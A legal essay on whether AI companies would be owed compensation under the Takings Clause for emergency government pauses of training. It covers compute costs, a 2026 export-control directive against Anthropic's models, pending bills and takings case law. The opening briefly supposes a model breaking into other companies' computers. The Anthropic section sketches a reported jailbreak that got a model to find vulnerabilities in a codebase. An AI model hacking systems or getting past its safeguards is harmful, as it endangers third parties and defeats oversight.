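# Compensating AI Companies for Emergency Pauses in Training: Temporary Takings Law and Its Incentives

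## Emergency pauses of AI training and the question of payment

An emergency pause of AI training is a government order that makes a company temporarily stop training an AI model because officials believe continuing would be dangerous. The model might have begun breaking into other companies' computers, for example, or a foreign state might be in the middle of stealing it. The pause might last a weekend or most of a year. The company stands to lose a lot of money even though it may have broken no law, which raises the question of whether the public should compensate it. In the United States, this is partly a constitutional question, because the Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to pay when it takes private property. It is also a policy question, because Congress can promise payment where the Constitution does not require it.

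The US government is not known to have ordered a company to stop a training run, so no court has ruled on whether such an order requires payment. The law that would apply grew out of disputes over land, mines, livestock and wartime factories. Some of the inferences needed to apply it to a data center are shaky.

### What a pause order would stop

Engineers train a model by repeatedly passing text, code and other data through a very large mathematical function and adjusting its billions of internal numbers (weights) until the outputs improve. Training usually starts with a long stage on general data, called pretraining, followed by stages in which the model practices tasks and a program or a person grades the results. A pause order could stop all training or only the largest runs. It could still let the company keep serving customers with finished models.

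Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, and one bill now before Congress sets its threshold at 10^25. If a single AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a fair figure for a good chip of 2023, then 10^25 operations take about 290,000 chip-days, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, those 10,000 chips draw 14 megawatts, about as much as ten thousand American homes. If chips rent for $2 an hour, 10,000 of them cost $480,000 a day even when idle, and a company with 100,000 chips committed to one run would pay $4.8 million for each day of a pause. These are assumed round numbers, but they show why the length of a pause matters so much.

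Idle chips may not be the company's largest loss. It still owes its researchers their salaries, and often owes its power supplier for reserved capacity. Worst for the company, a rival may have released a better model by the time its own comes out two months late. A pause destroys very little, however, because engineers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and can resume from the last one. The company can also use the chips for other work during the pause, if the order allows it. An order that forbids this could therefore cost several times as much as one of the same length that permits it.

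It also matters whether the government only restricts what a company does with its property or takes the property over. A stop order forbids training but leaves the company in possession of its chips, buildings and models. A custody order gives the government possession or control, for example by having agents take over the data center or a federal laboratory take charge of the weights. Even if the daily loss is the same under both orders, courts treat physical appropriation as a taking more or less automatically, while they usually judge a restriction on use by weighing the circumstances under the *Penn Central* test.

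The effect of a pause on a company also depends on who else has to stop. An order against one company gives its competitors a lead, while an order against the whole industry roughly preserves the domestic ranking and gives each company some protection from the risks the others were taking. AI executives care about this. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, lists several of their statements, including one by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too.

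### The Takings Clause and the *Armstrong* principle

The Takings Clause is the last clause of the Fifth Amendment: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." It requires the government to pay when it uses eminent domain, its existing power to acquire property against the owner's will. Just compensation is usually the market value of what the government took. For a temporary taking, it is usually a fair rent.

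Government also has a power, called the police power, to restrict what people do with their property in order to protect public health and safety, and it normally pays nothing when it does so. A city that closes a restaurant with rats in the kitchen does not owe the owner for lost business. The police power belongs to the states, and the federal government has to rely on powers the Constitution lists, such as the power over interstate commerce, but courts reason about federal safety rules in much the same way. Most of the difficulty in takings law is in separating the police power from the power to take property. Since 1922 the Supreme Court has accepted that a restriction can go so far that it amounts to a taking, even if no one has seized or occupied the property. This is called a regulatory taking, and a company under a stop order would have to argue that it had suffered one.

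In an ordinary eminent domain case, the government admits that it is taking property and starts the proceedings itself. An agency that issues a safety order does not admit to a taking, so the owner has to sue afterwards for compensation and prove that the order amounted to one. This is called an inverse condemnation suit, and any claim over an order to pause training would almost certainly take this form.

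Discussions of who should pay usually start with *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). A Maine shipbuilder defaulted on a contract to build boats for the Navy, and the government took over the unfinished hulls and materials under the contract. Suppliers whom the shipbuilder had not paid held liens on this property, which gave them a right under state law to be paid out of it. Because no one can enforce a lien against the United States without its consent, the liens became worthless when the government took title. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking of the liens and that the suppliers were entitled to compensation. In a passage lawyers still quote, Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Takings Clause keeps government from placing on a few people burdens which, "in all fairness and justice, should be borne by the public as a ..."

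Under the *Armstrong* principle, an AI company that must stand idle for two months so that everyone else is safer could argue that it should be paid for carrying a public burden. This argument assumes that the burden was the public's to begin with. The suppliers in *Armstrong* had only delivered materials and waited for payment, whereas a company whose own model caused the emergency looks more like the owner of the rat-infested restaurant. The principle does not settle which of these a given AI company resembles, and courts have treated it more as a statement of the clause's purpose than as a rule that decides cases.

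### Compensation, indemnity and immunity

People debating how to protect companies in an emergency often confuse compensation, indemnity and immunity. Compensation, in the constitutional sense, is what the government owes because it took property, as it owed the suppliers in *Armstrong* for their liens. An indemnity is a promise to cover specified losses whether or not the Constitution requires it. Congress has put such promises in many statutes, including one under which the Department of Agriculture pays farmers for poultry it orders destroyed to contain bird flu. Immunity protects a company from other people's lawsuits. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 gives immunity to makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products, but it doesn't cover their losses when their factories are idle.

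An AI company might want all three after a pause. Immunity would help if customers sued for breach of contract because a promised model never arrived, but it would not reimburse the company for what it spent on idle chips.

### The Anthropic directive of June 2026

The closest thing to a pause order so far came on June 12, 2026, when the AI company Anthropic received a US government directive about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The legal basis was export control law, which limits the sale of sensitive technology abroad. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a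 US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known use of export control powers of this kind.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specifics about the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. This is only Anthropic's account, and the company had every reason to play the problem down, but it does show how little the government had to put in writing before the order took effect.

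Anthropic then switched both models off for everybody. The order did not direct a general public shutdown, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, but Anthropic said it had to cut off all customers to be sure of complying. Its other models stayed available. Access to the two models began to return on July 1, nineteen days after the directive.

The directive suspended access to finished models but did not order Anthropic to stop any training, so it was not a pause order in the sense used here. Its ban on foreign employees using the two models may still have slowed research, but that is a guess.

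The cost of the nineteen days is unclear. In its statement, Anthropic did not estimate its losses or ask for money. It called the order a misunderstanding, apologized to customers and said it was working to restore access. It said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order had not met that standard. It is also unclear whether the company raised the question of payment privately or the government offered any.

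A claim would have faced a causation problem anyway. The order covered foreign nationals, but much of the lost business must have come from Americans. Government lawyers would have argued that Anthropic chose to give up that business. Anthropic would have answered that it could not check every user's nationality on a Friday evening. An order to pause training could raise the same dispute if, for example, a company stopped ten runs to be sure of stopping the one that worried officials.

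### Proposals for a power to pause training

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes further than the other proposals. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains and pause work on advanced AI. The pause would cover systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, begin immediately, and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

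This is an industry-wide stop order with no end date. Staffing a new cabinet department could easily take years, and the longer a pause runs, the harder it becomes to call it temporary. Parts of the bill also go beyond a pause. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile commentary that quotes the text, notes that no one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors themselves have said today's models have. A company barred from possessing its model would lose the model as well as training time.

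*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, lists the ban, the pause, the new agency, and penalties that include up to 20 years in prison and a "corporate death penalty", but it doesn't mention compensation. This is only weak evidence about the full text, since a short summary can leave things out. Even if the statute itself were silent, companies could still claim just compensation under the Constitution, but they would have to sue to get it. The sponsors would probably say that the companies deserve nothing. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the pause as holding Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to their own past promises to halt development if safeguards fell behind, and it is hard to see why taxpayers should pay a company for doing what it said it would do.

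The bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report. Reason reports that Casar has since talked about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, aimed only at AI that designs and builds better AI, and that he thinks this version might draw some Republican support.

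Other bills address training pauses only indirectly. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (March 2026) targets data centers, not training runs. The AI Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, in the text on congress.wiki, defines deployment as releasing, selling or otherwise giving access to a system outside the developer's custody. A rule limited to deployment so defined would not cover a model still in training on the company's own machines.

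### Two claims about payment

If Congress created a power to pause AI training, supporters of compensation could argue that a promise to pay would restrain officials and make their orders easier to accept. An agency that had to pay several million dollars a day would ask whether a tenth week of the pause was worth it, while one that paid nothing could ignore the cost, which economists call fiscal illusion. A president who wanted to use a pause to punish an unfriendly company would have to compensate that company. A company that expected full compensation would have less reason to fight the order in court or to keep quiet about a dangerous result.

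Opponents could answer that compensation would lead to more pauses and more of the emergencies that prompt them. The companies are the most likely to object to a needless order, and they would have less reason to if they were paid. Taxpayers would pay but hardly notice, so well-meaning officials might order pauses too often or for too long. A company that knew the government would cover its losses could also push a risky training run further than it otherwise would, a problem known in insurance as moral hazard.

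Each side is guessing how both officials and companies behave, and it could be right about one and wrong about the other. Payment might make officials more careful and companies less careful. Its effects would also depend largely on whose budget the money came from and on whether a company that helped cause the emergency could collect.

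## When a temporary restriction counts as a taking

Courts follow a fairly settled sequence to decide whether there has been a taking. They ask whether the claimant owned what it says it lost, and then whether the government took possession of it or only restricted its use. For a restriction, they look for a per se rule that decides the case. Usually there isn't one, so they apply the *Penn Central* test, under which owners seldom win. Courts use this test for nearly every restriction that officials plan as temporary.

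### Possession and restriction

A takings claimant must first have a property right. Landowners clearly have one, so the dispute is over what it includes, which courts decide mostly from state law.

Whether the government has seized property or only restricted its use often decides the case. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court majority explained that the government must automatically pay for property it seizes, however small the piece or short the stay. The United States had to pay for buildings it occupied for part of World War II, and a government that gives a cable company a strip of a landlord's roof has to pay for the strip. A law that stops the same landlord from evicting tenants who refuse a rent increase may cost the landlord far more, but it only restricts the property's use, so payment is not automatic. The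 Court's reason was largely practical. Most land-use rules affect somebody's property value, and they are so widespread that few governments could afford to regulate if every rule were an automatic taking. Seizures are rare and easy to identify.

An intrusion doesn't have to be continuous to count as a taking. The National Association of Home Builders' *U.S. Supreme Court Embraces Property Owner's Right to Exclude* (2021) describes a California regulation that let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court held that this was a physical taking, even though the farmer still owned the land and could keep farming it.

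Some cases are hard to classify. When the federal government redirected water that a water district had a right to use, a lower court treated this as a regulatory matter, and on March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the district's appeal. The Washington Legal Foundation, which filed a brief supporting the district, is an interested party, but it is right that this classification greatly reduces an owner's chance of being paid (WLF's *United Water Conservation District v. United States* (2026)).

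### Total loss: the *Lucas* rule

The main per se rule for restrictions comes from *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). David Lucas paid $975,000 for two residential lots on the coast, and a 1988 state law then stopped him from building on them. The trial court found that the lots had become valueless and ordered the state to pay $1,232,387.50. The Supreme Court held that a regulation is a taking if it deprives an owner of all economically beneficial use of land, regardless of how important the regulation's purpose is.

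The rule is very narrow. An owner who has lost 95 percent of the land's value doesn't qualify and has to argue under *Penn Central*. The Court also made an exception for uses that the state's property or nuisance law already prohibited (nuisance law lets neighbors and officials stop activities that harm others). The owner never had a right to those uses, so a statute that forbids them again isn't a taking.

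The ban in *Lucas* didn't last long. In 1990, while the case was on appeal, South Carolina amended the law so that Lucas might have obtained a special permit. The justices still treated the ban as permanent because the state courts had decided the case on that basis, and this became important ten years later.

### The *Penn Central* test

In *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), the owner of Grand Central Terminal challenged the city's landmark law, which had blocked its plan to build an office tower above the station. The Supreme Court found no taking. It has since applied the three factors from that case to restrictions that no per se rule covers.

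To assess economic effect, the court compares the property's value under the restriction with its value without it. The court must consider the whole property, not just the part the restriction affects most. In Penn Central's case, that meant the whole city block and not just the air above the station. Even a very large loss may not be enough for a taking. During the Lake Tahoe litigation, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit cited two cases that owners had lost, one over a zoning law that cut a property's value by 75 percent and the other over a restriction that cut a property's value from $2,000,000 to $100,000.

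To assess *investment-backed expectations*, the court asks what the owner could reasonably have counted on when it invested. It considers the rules then in force and whether a sensible buyer would have foreseen new ones. An owner who bought before a restriction existed has a stronger claim than one who bought afterwards, but the date of purchase alone isn't decisive.

Courts consider the character of the government's action. An owner has a stronger claim if the action resembles a physical invasion, and a weaker one if it is part of a general program that burdens and benefits the same large group of people or if it responds to a serious public danger. A court may also look at whether officials singled out one owner or acted in bad faith.

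There is no formula for combining the three factors. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor called them "important guideposts", and the Court has not been much more precise than that.

A recent Ohio case involved a suspension much like a stop order on AI training. AWMS Water Solutions began pumping wastewater into underground wells under state permits in 2014. Investigators traced earthquakes to its main well, and the state suspended operations that September. The order on the main well lasted until May 2021, according to Ohio's Eleventh District Court of Appeals (2024). That court found a partial taking, meaning a taking under *Penn Central* without a total loss, but the Ohio Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in April 2026 (Court News Ohio's *State Not Required to Compensate Operator for Temporary Shut Down of*). The Supreme Court reasoned in large part that the company had entered a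 heavily regulated business understanding that more regulation might follow, so it had no investment-backed expectation of being able to continue (inversecondemnation's *Ohio* (2026)). The court later refused to reconsider (The Business Journal's *Ohio Supreme Court declines to reconsider injection well ruling*).

Ohio judges applied the federal test and required no payment for shutting one company's well for more than six and a half years, though their decision does not bind federal courts.

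### *First English*: repeal does not cancel the bill

The Supreme Court's best-known ruling on temporary takings followed a flood at Lutherglen, a 21-acre campground owned by a Lutheran church in a canyon north of Los Angeles. In July 1977, a fire burned 3,860 acres of forest above the canyon, which was then likely to flood because there was no vegetation to slow the water. On February 9 and 10, 1978, a storm dropped eleven inches of rain. The flood swept away the camp's buildings and drowned ten people elsewhere along its path. A group of handicapped children would have been at the camp that week if their visit hadn't been postponed.

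In January 1979, Los Angeles County adopted an interim ordinance, effective immediately, that barred building or rebuilding in the flood zone. About a month later the church sued for money, alleging that the ordinance denied it all use of Lutherglen.

Under California's rule, an owner could ask a court to strike down a regulation that went too far, but could collect money only if the government kept the regulation in force after losing. The owner got nothing for the months or years before the ruling. The state courts applied this rule and threw out the church's claim without deciding whether the ordinance had taken anything.

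In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church of Glendale v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected California's rule by six votes to three. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that the Constitution itself requires the government to pay, starting when the taking begins. During World War II, the government had taken buildings for a few years at a time, and no one doubted that it owed rent. The church had been waiting since 1979, longer than some of those occupations had lasted. A government that loses a takings case can still repeal the regulation, amend it, or buy the property. But if the regulation has already taken all use of the property, the government must pay for the time the regulation was in effect, whichever option it chooses.

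The Court decided only the remedy. It assumed that a taking had occurred because the California courts had done so. It left open whether the ordinance had denied the church all use of the land, and whether the county might owe nothing because this was a safety regulation. It also did not address "normal delays" in granting building permits and changing zoning. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that the majority had answered a question the case didn't properly present. He also disputed that a regulation that would be a taking if permanent must be one if temporary.

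The case then went back to California, and the church lost. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles*, Johnson (1989), writing for a three-judge state appeals court, gave two reasons and held that either was enough. The first was that the ordinance was meant to prevent deaths, the most important purpose a regulation can have, and left the church some use of its land. Campers could still pitch tents, cook meals and play games, and eight of the 21 acres lay outside the restricted zone. The second was that the ordinance was a reasonable moratorium that gave the county time to find out what it could safely allow. The county's study took less than two years, and officials spent roughly six more months on hearings and drafting before adopting permanent rules in August 1981. The judges thought this delay was reasonable given what was at stake.

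The two ordinances were dated January 1979 and August 1981, 31 months apart. The Supreme Court later said in a footnote that the period was more than six years, but those dates don't support that. The church whose name is on the leading decision about paying for temporary takings lost its own claim for payment when the justices declined to hear its case again.

Most people who talk about pausing AI mean something close to a safety ban that lasts while officials study a danger. Johnson's first reason overlaps with the necessity defense and other emergency rules, but the moratorium reason doesn't require an emergency and would apply even to an ordinary planning study.

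### *Tahoe-Sierra*: no automatic payment for a temporary ban

After *First English*, owners could argue that a temporary ban on all use was the same kind of taking Lucas had suffered, only shorter. The Supreme Court considered that argument in 2002.

Building around Lake Tahoe, on the border between California and Nevada, had been washing nutrients into its famously clear water and feeding algae. In 1980 the two states and Congress told a regional agency to write environmental standards and a new land-use plan. The agency stopped nearly all building on the most sensitive land in August 1981 while it worked on them. When the plan wasn't ready two years later, the agency adopted a stricter moratorium that lasted until April 1984. Together, the two restrictions lasted 32 months. The plaintiffs included about 400 owners of vacant lots, most of whom wanted to build a holiday or retirement home.

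The trial judge found no taking under *Penn Central*. Owners in the area held a lot for an average of 25 years before building on it, so a typical buyer couldn't have counted on building within any particular six years. The owners had also offered no evidence of how much value each lot had lost. But the judge held that the moratoria had temporarily denied all economic use and were therefore takings under *Lucas*. The owners did not appeal the *Penn Central* finding and relied entirely on a per se rule under which any ban on all economic use, however short, would require payment.

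The landowners lost six to three in the U.S. Supreme Court. Stevens, who had dissented in *First English*, wrote the majority opinion, and Rehnquist wrote the main dissent. The Court held that *First English* decided only what the government owes once a taking has occurred, not whether a temporary ban is a taking.

*Lucas* didn't help the owners either, because it concerned a permanent loss. To rely on it, they had to treat the 32 months as a separate piece of property, all of which the agency had taken. The majority refused to divide ownership this way, because ownership of land extends into the future and a court has to count all of it. If owners could define their property as the period of the ban, every ban would be a total loss, and so would every wait for a building permit.

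On this view, a temporary ban can hardly ever destroy all the value of land, because the value comes back when the ban ends. At an assumed discount rate of 5 percent a year, having to wait 32 months to build lowers a lot's value by about 12 percent, and waiting six years lowers it by about 25 percent. An owner who measured only the 32 months would call the loss 100 percent. Lots at Tahoe did keep some value. The Forest Service bought 215 of them on the California side during the first moratorium, at an average of more than $19,000, and another 167 during the second, at an average of more than $29,000.

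This argument works well for land, which doesn't wear out, but it is weaker for anything that loses value as it ages. The Court had no reason to consider such property.

The majority also worried about where the owners' rule would lead. Police close off crime scenes and health inspectors shut restaurants, and a city would have to pay for each closure. There would be an odd mismatch with *Lucas*, too. Someone who permanently lost 95 percent of the use of a property would have to go through *Penn Central*, while someone who lost all use for five days would be paid automatically. And the owners at Tahoe got something back, since each of them was safe from the neighbors' building while the agency worked on its plan. (The Court feared as well that having to pay would push officials to rush their planning.)

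Stevens wrote that temporary bans are neither always nor never takings, and that courts should consider their length among other factors. He added that a moratorium of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism". This is a fairly weak warning, because the same passage accepts the trial judge's finding that 32 months was not unreasonable in this case. The Court left time limits on moratoria to state legislatures, many of which have set them, from six months in Colorado to three years in Michigan.

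Rehnquist thought the restriction had lasted nearly six years rather than the 32 months the majority counted. The 1984 plan was supposed to let some building resume, but California sued the day it was adopted, and a court blocked it until a revised plan replaced it in 1987. The court blocked the plan because it violated the agency's own environmental standards, so Rehnquist thought the agency was responsible for the whole period. The majority answered that the owners had not contested the lower court's ruling on this point and that only the 32 months were before it.

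His deeper objection was to the distinction between temporary and permanent bans. The "permanent" ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years, while this "temporary" one had lasted almost six. If the result depended on the label, he argued, governments would call every ban temporary and keep extending it. He compared the moratorium to a lease. If the agency had rented the lots for six years to keep them empty, it would have owed rent, and the owners would have been no worse off than they were under the moratorium. He accepted that ordinary permit delays require no payment, because everyone who buys land expects them. He thought the same principle might cover short moratoria, but six years was far longer than any that state law traditionally allowed.

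The majority replied that a lease gives the government possession, including the right to use the land and keep others out, and a moratorium does not. That is true, but it doesn't fully answer the dissent, because compensation depends on what the owner lost and not on what the government gained, as *First English* repeats. The owner of an idle lot has lost its use either way. The majority did have a practical point in its favor, which was that governments restrict property all the time and seldom seize it. Six justices thought that was enough, and their rule would apply to a company under a stop order.

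### *Arkansas Game and Fish*: temporary acts, lasting damage

Ten years later the Court rejected a rule that would have helped the government. The Arkansas Game and Fish Commission owns 23,000 acres of forest, 115 miles downstream from a federal dam. In 1993 the Army Corps of Engineers began releasing water more slowly in the autumn to give farmers a longer harvest, so it had to keep releasing water into the spring and summer, when the trees grow. The Corps renewed this schedule each year until 2000, over the commission's repeated objections. During the growing season the river reached six feet on about 91 days a year, up from 65. The flooding weakened the roots, and when a moderate drought came in 1999 and 2000, so many trees died that the commission lost more than 18 million board feet of timber.

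The trial court awarded it $5,778,757, according to Justia's *AR Game & Fish Comm'n v. United States*, for the timber and the cost of restoring the land. The appeals court reversed, on the ground that flooding can be a taking only if it is permanent or bound to recur. Justice Ginsburg (2012), in *Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States*, rejected that rule for the Supreme Court. Temporary flooding has no automatic exemption, and a court has to weigh these matters:

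- how long the interference lasted
- whether officials intended it, or could have foreseen that it would result from what they did
- what kind of land it was, and what the owner could reasonably expect to do with it
- how severe the interference was

The Court didn't reinstate the award. The government still disputed the cause of the damage, its foreseeability and the amount, and the justices sent those questions back to the appeals court.

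Ginsburg wrote about "regulation or temporary physical invasion" together, so duration is at least a factor in both kinds of case. The facts were unusually good for the owner, though, because the temporary flooding left dead trees and a swamp, whereas the lots at Tahoe were undamaged when the moratoria ended. An owner has a better argument if the restriction causes damage that outlasts it than if the only loss is time.

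It isn't entirely clear how this decision fits with the later one about union organizers. In 2012 the Court applied a case-by-case test to a temporary physical invasion, but in 2021 it treated part-time access to a farm as an automatic taking. There is a line between an intrusion that merely damages property and one that takes a right of entry, but the Court didn't draw it very exactly in these two cases.

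### How the restriction came to be temporary

Taken together, these decisions treat restrictions of the same length differently depending on why they ended.

If officials intend from the start for a ban to be temporary, *Tahoe-Sierra* applies and the owner has to win under *Penn Central*. The ban doesn't need a fixed end date. The first Tahoe moratorium was to last until the agency finished its plan. The trial judge thought this kept it from being truly temporary, but the Supreme Court treated it as temporary.

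The rule is different for a ban that was meant to be permanent but ended early because a legislature repealed it or a court struck it down. If the ban denied all economic use of land while it was in force, the owner can invoke *Lucas* to show a taking and *First English* to collect for the time it lasted. The majority in *Tahoe-Sierra* left the holding of *First English* intact. It seems, then, that two owners could each lose three years' use of identical land and only one be paid, because officials had meant one ban to be permanent and the other temporary. That result supports Rehnquist's complaint about labels.

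While officials consider a permit or a plan, the owner normally has to bear any fall in the property's value as one of the "incidents of ownership", unless the delay is extraordinary. The Court has never said how long a delay must be to count as extraordinary, and the reason for the delay seems to matter as much as its length. In *Tahoe-Sierra* the trial judge had found that the agency worked diligently and in good faith. Without that finding, Stevens wrote, the Court might have concluded that the agency was stalling. He also saw little difference between announcing a moratorium and quietly delaying every permit application, and didn't want to penalize an agency for being open about the delay.

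The table gives the length and result of some of these restrictions.

| Restriction | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in granting a federal permit (*Dufau*, 1990) | 16 months | No taking |
| Coastal building ban (*Lucas*) | Less than 2 years | Taking, because the Court treated the ban as permanent |
| Moratorium beside a Minnesota highway | 2 years | No taking |
| Moratorium at a national monument in New Mexico | 30 months | No taking |
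| Interim flood ordinance (*First English*, on remand) | 31 months | No taking |
| Lake Tahoe moratoria | 32 months | No per se taking; the owners did not appeal their loss under *Penn Central* |
| Ohio well suspension (AWMS) | About 80 months | No taking |

The *Tahoe-Sierra* majority chose three of the table's cases (the federal permit, the Minnesota highway and the New Mexico monument) because they supported its view, so the table probably makes owners' chances look worse than they are. Even so, the one owner who won did so because the Court treated his loss as total and permanent.

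### Decisions of 2025 and 2026

No Supreme Court decision of 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed this test. The closest, *Pung v. Isabella County* (June 23, 2026), concerned how much the government owes, not whether it has taken anything. The Court held that when a county sells a home for unpaid taxes, the baseline for just compensation is the price at a fairly run public auction, not a hypothetical market value (Mayer Brown (2026)).

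Two pending cases raise related questions. In one, North Dakota landowners want a pipeline company that used eminent domain against them to pay their legal fees (Farah, *Supreme Court grants North Dakota pipeline case*, 2026). After the argument in November, they seemed likely to lose, according to Reason's *Supreme Court seems skeptical of property owners in natural gas pipeline case* (2026). In the other, *Grand v. City of University Heights*, the Supreme Court will decide whether someone bringing a religious freedom claim must first wait for local officials to reach a final decision, as owners with takings claims already must. One concern, raised on the property-rights blog inversecondemnation, is that the justices will free every other constitutional claim from this requirement and entrench it for takings (*SCOTUS Will Answer Whether Williamson County Final Decision Ripeness Governs Free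 Exercise*, 2026).

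## Why emergency and safety orders usually go uncompensated

Owners seldom win under *Penn Central*, and an emergency makes winning even harder. Courts have excused governments from paying for closed mines and gyms, felled trees, and burned oil terminals. Owners have occasionally won, mostly when the government took possession of their property or forced them to let someone else stay on it.

### Gold mines closed, a coal mine seized

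The closest precedent to a stop order on AI training is a wartime order that closed gold mines. In 1942 American copper mines were running out of skilled miners, because the Army drafted some and others left for better-paid work in shipyards and aircraft factories. The War Production Board had power over scarce materials, equipment and supplies, but it could not tell civilians where to work. On October 8 it issued Limitation Order L-208, which required "nonessential" gold mines to close, in the hope that their miners would move to copper mines.

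The mines had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to stop everything except basic upkeep. The order exempted small mines, including underground ones that had produced 1,200 tons of ore or less in 1941, as long as they kept to 100 tons a month. Mills and machine shops could keep filling high-priority orders. An owner facing "exceptional and unreasonable hardship" could appeal by letter, and the Board made several exceptions. The order lasted almost 33 months, about as long as the Lake Tahoe moratoria, and ended on June 30, 1945.

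Closing the gold mines did very little for copper production. The Board's own mining division had warned that few miners would move, but the Army pressed for the closure anyway. It was reluctant to release some 4,000 soldiers with mining experience while gold mines were still running. According to the U.S. Court of Claims, which then heard money claims against the federal government, no more than 100 gold miners went to other mines and stayed for a year. In *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956), the court ruled that six mining companies were entitled to compensation. It rejected claims from three others because earlier rules had already cut off their supplies, and they had not shown that they could have kept operating without the order.

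In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing to the owners of gold mines it had ordered closed. The government had estimated that it would owe $30 million to $60 million if the owners won, more than ten times that in today's money. Justice Harold Burton's majority opinion stressed that the government had never occupied or used the mines and had no need for the gold. A ban on using scarce mining equipment would have closed the mines just the same without being a taking, and Burton didn't see why a direct order to close should be treated differently. He accepted that moving miners to copper had been a dominant aim. He thought the Board had considered the matter carefully, and he did not fault it for the poor result. He also considered temporary economic restrictions in wartime "insignificant when compared to the widespread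 uncompensated loss of life and freedom".

The gold mine owners lost almost three years of production and received no compensation, even though nobody claimed that gold mining was dangerous. The government would seem to have an even stronger argument against compensating a business that is itself the danger. But Burton relied heavily on the fact of total war, in which nearly everyone was giving something up. It isn't clear how much of his reasoning would apply in a peacetime emergency that cost a few companies a great deal and everyone else very little.

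Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. He wrote that L-208 was the only order of the war that by its terms shut down a lawful and productive industry, and that the mines had no other use. The government wanted the mines idle and their miners released, and the order gave it both. It would have had to pay if it had seized the mines and left them empty, and Harlan refused to let the result depend on whether officials had taken "the ceremonial step of planting the American flag".

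In 1943 the U.S. government took over coal mines to avert a national strike. It had the mines fly the flag while their usual managers kept running them. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co., Inc.* (1951) that this was a taking. Pewee Coal recovered only the part of its operating loss that government control had caused, which was the little over $2,000 it had spent on a wage increase.

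If the test is what the owners lost, Harlan was plainly right, because the gold companies lost far more than Pewee Coal did. But the Court has continued to distinguish between taking possession of property and restricting its use. Rehnquist made an argument similar to Harlan's in his *Tahoe-Sierra* dissent, where he compared the moratorium to a lease.

### The police-power ground

Courts often deny owners compensation for losses caused by safety rules. They reason that nobody owns a right to endanger others, so a law that forbids a dangerous use takes nothing from the owner.

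The classic case is *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas in 1877, when making beer was legal. A few years later the state banned beer-making, which cut the building's value from about $10,000 to about $2,500. The Supreme Court held that banning a use of property is not a taking if the legislature validly considers that use harmful to health, morals or safety, so the state owed Mugler no compensation even though he had built the brewery in good faith.

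*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) went further. Cedar rust is a fungus that does little harm to red cedars but spreads from them to apple trees and ruins the crop. Virginia allowed an official to order infected cedars near orchards cut down. The owners could keep the wood and got $100 toward the cost of felling, but they got nothing for the standing trees or the lower value of their land, even though their ornamental cedars had been lawful. The Court reasoned that the state had to sacrifice either the cedars or the apples, and that it could save the apples because they were more valuable.

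That is not the same as saying the cedar owners had no right to endanger others. One could as easily say the orchards were in the wrong place. Officials can describe nearly any restriction as preventing harm. The Court recognized this in *Lucas*, so a government that has destroyed all economic use of land can't avoid paying just by naming a harm that existing law didn't already prohibit.

For smaller losses, courts usually weigh public safety against the owner as one factor under *Penn Central*, but some treat it as enough on its own to defeat the claim, as the California court did with the flood ordinance.

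### The necessity defense

The necessity defense applies even when the owner has endangered nobody. In the traditional example, officials may blow up a house in the path of a city fire to stop the flames from spreading, and at common law they owe its owner nothing.

The leading modern case is *United States v. Caltex* (1952). As Japanese troops approached Manila in December 1941, the US Army demolished oil companies' terminals there so that the enemy couldn't use them. The government later paid for the fuel and vehicles that the Army had used or destroyed, but it refused to pay for the terminals. The Supreme Court ruled that the government didn't have to pay for them, comparing the demolition to destroying houses to stop a fire from spreading. Justices Hugo Black and William O. Douglas dissented, arguing that the public should pay for property destroyed to help win the war.

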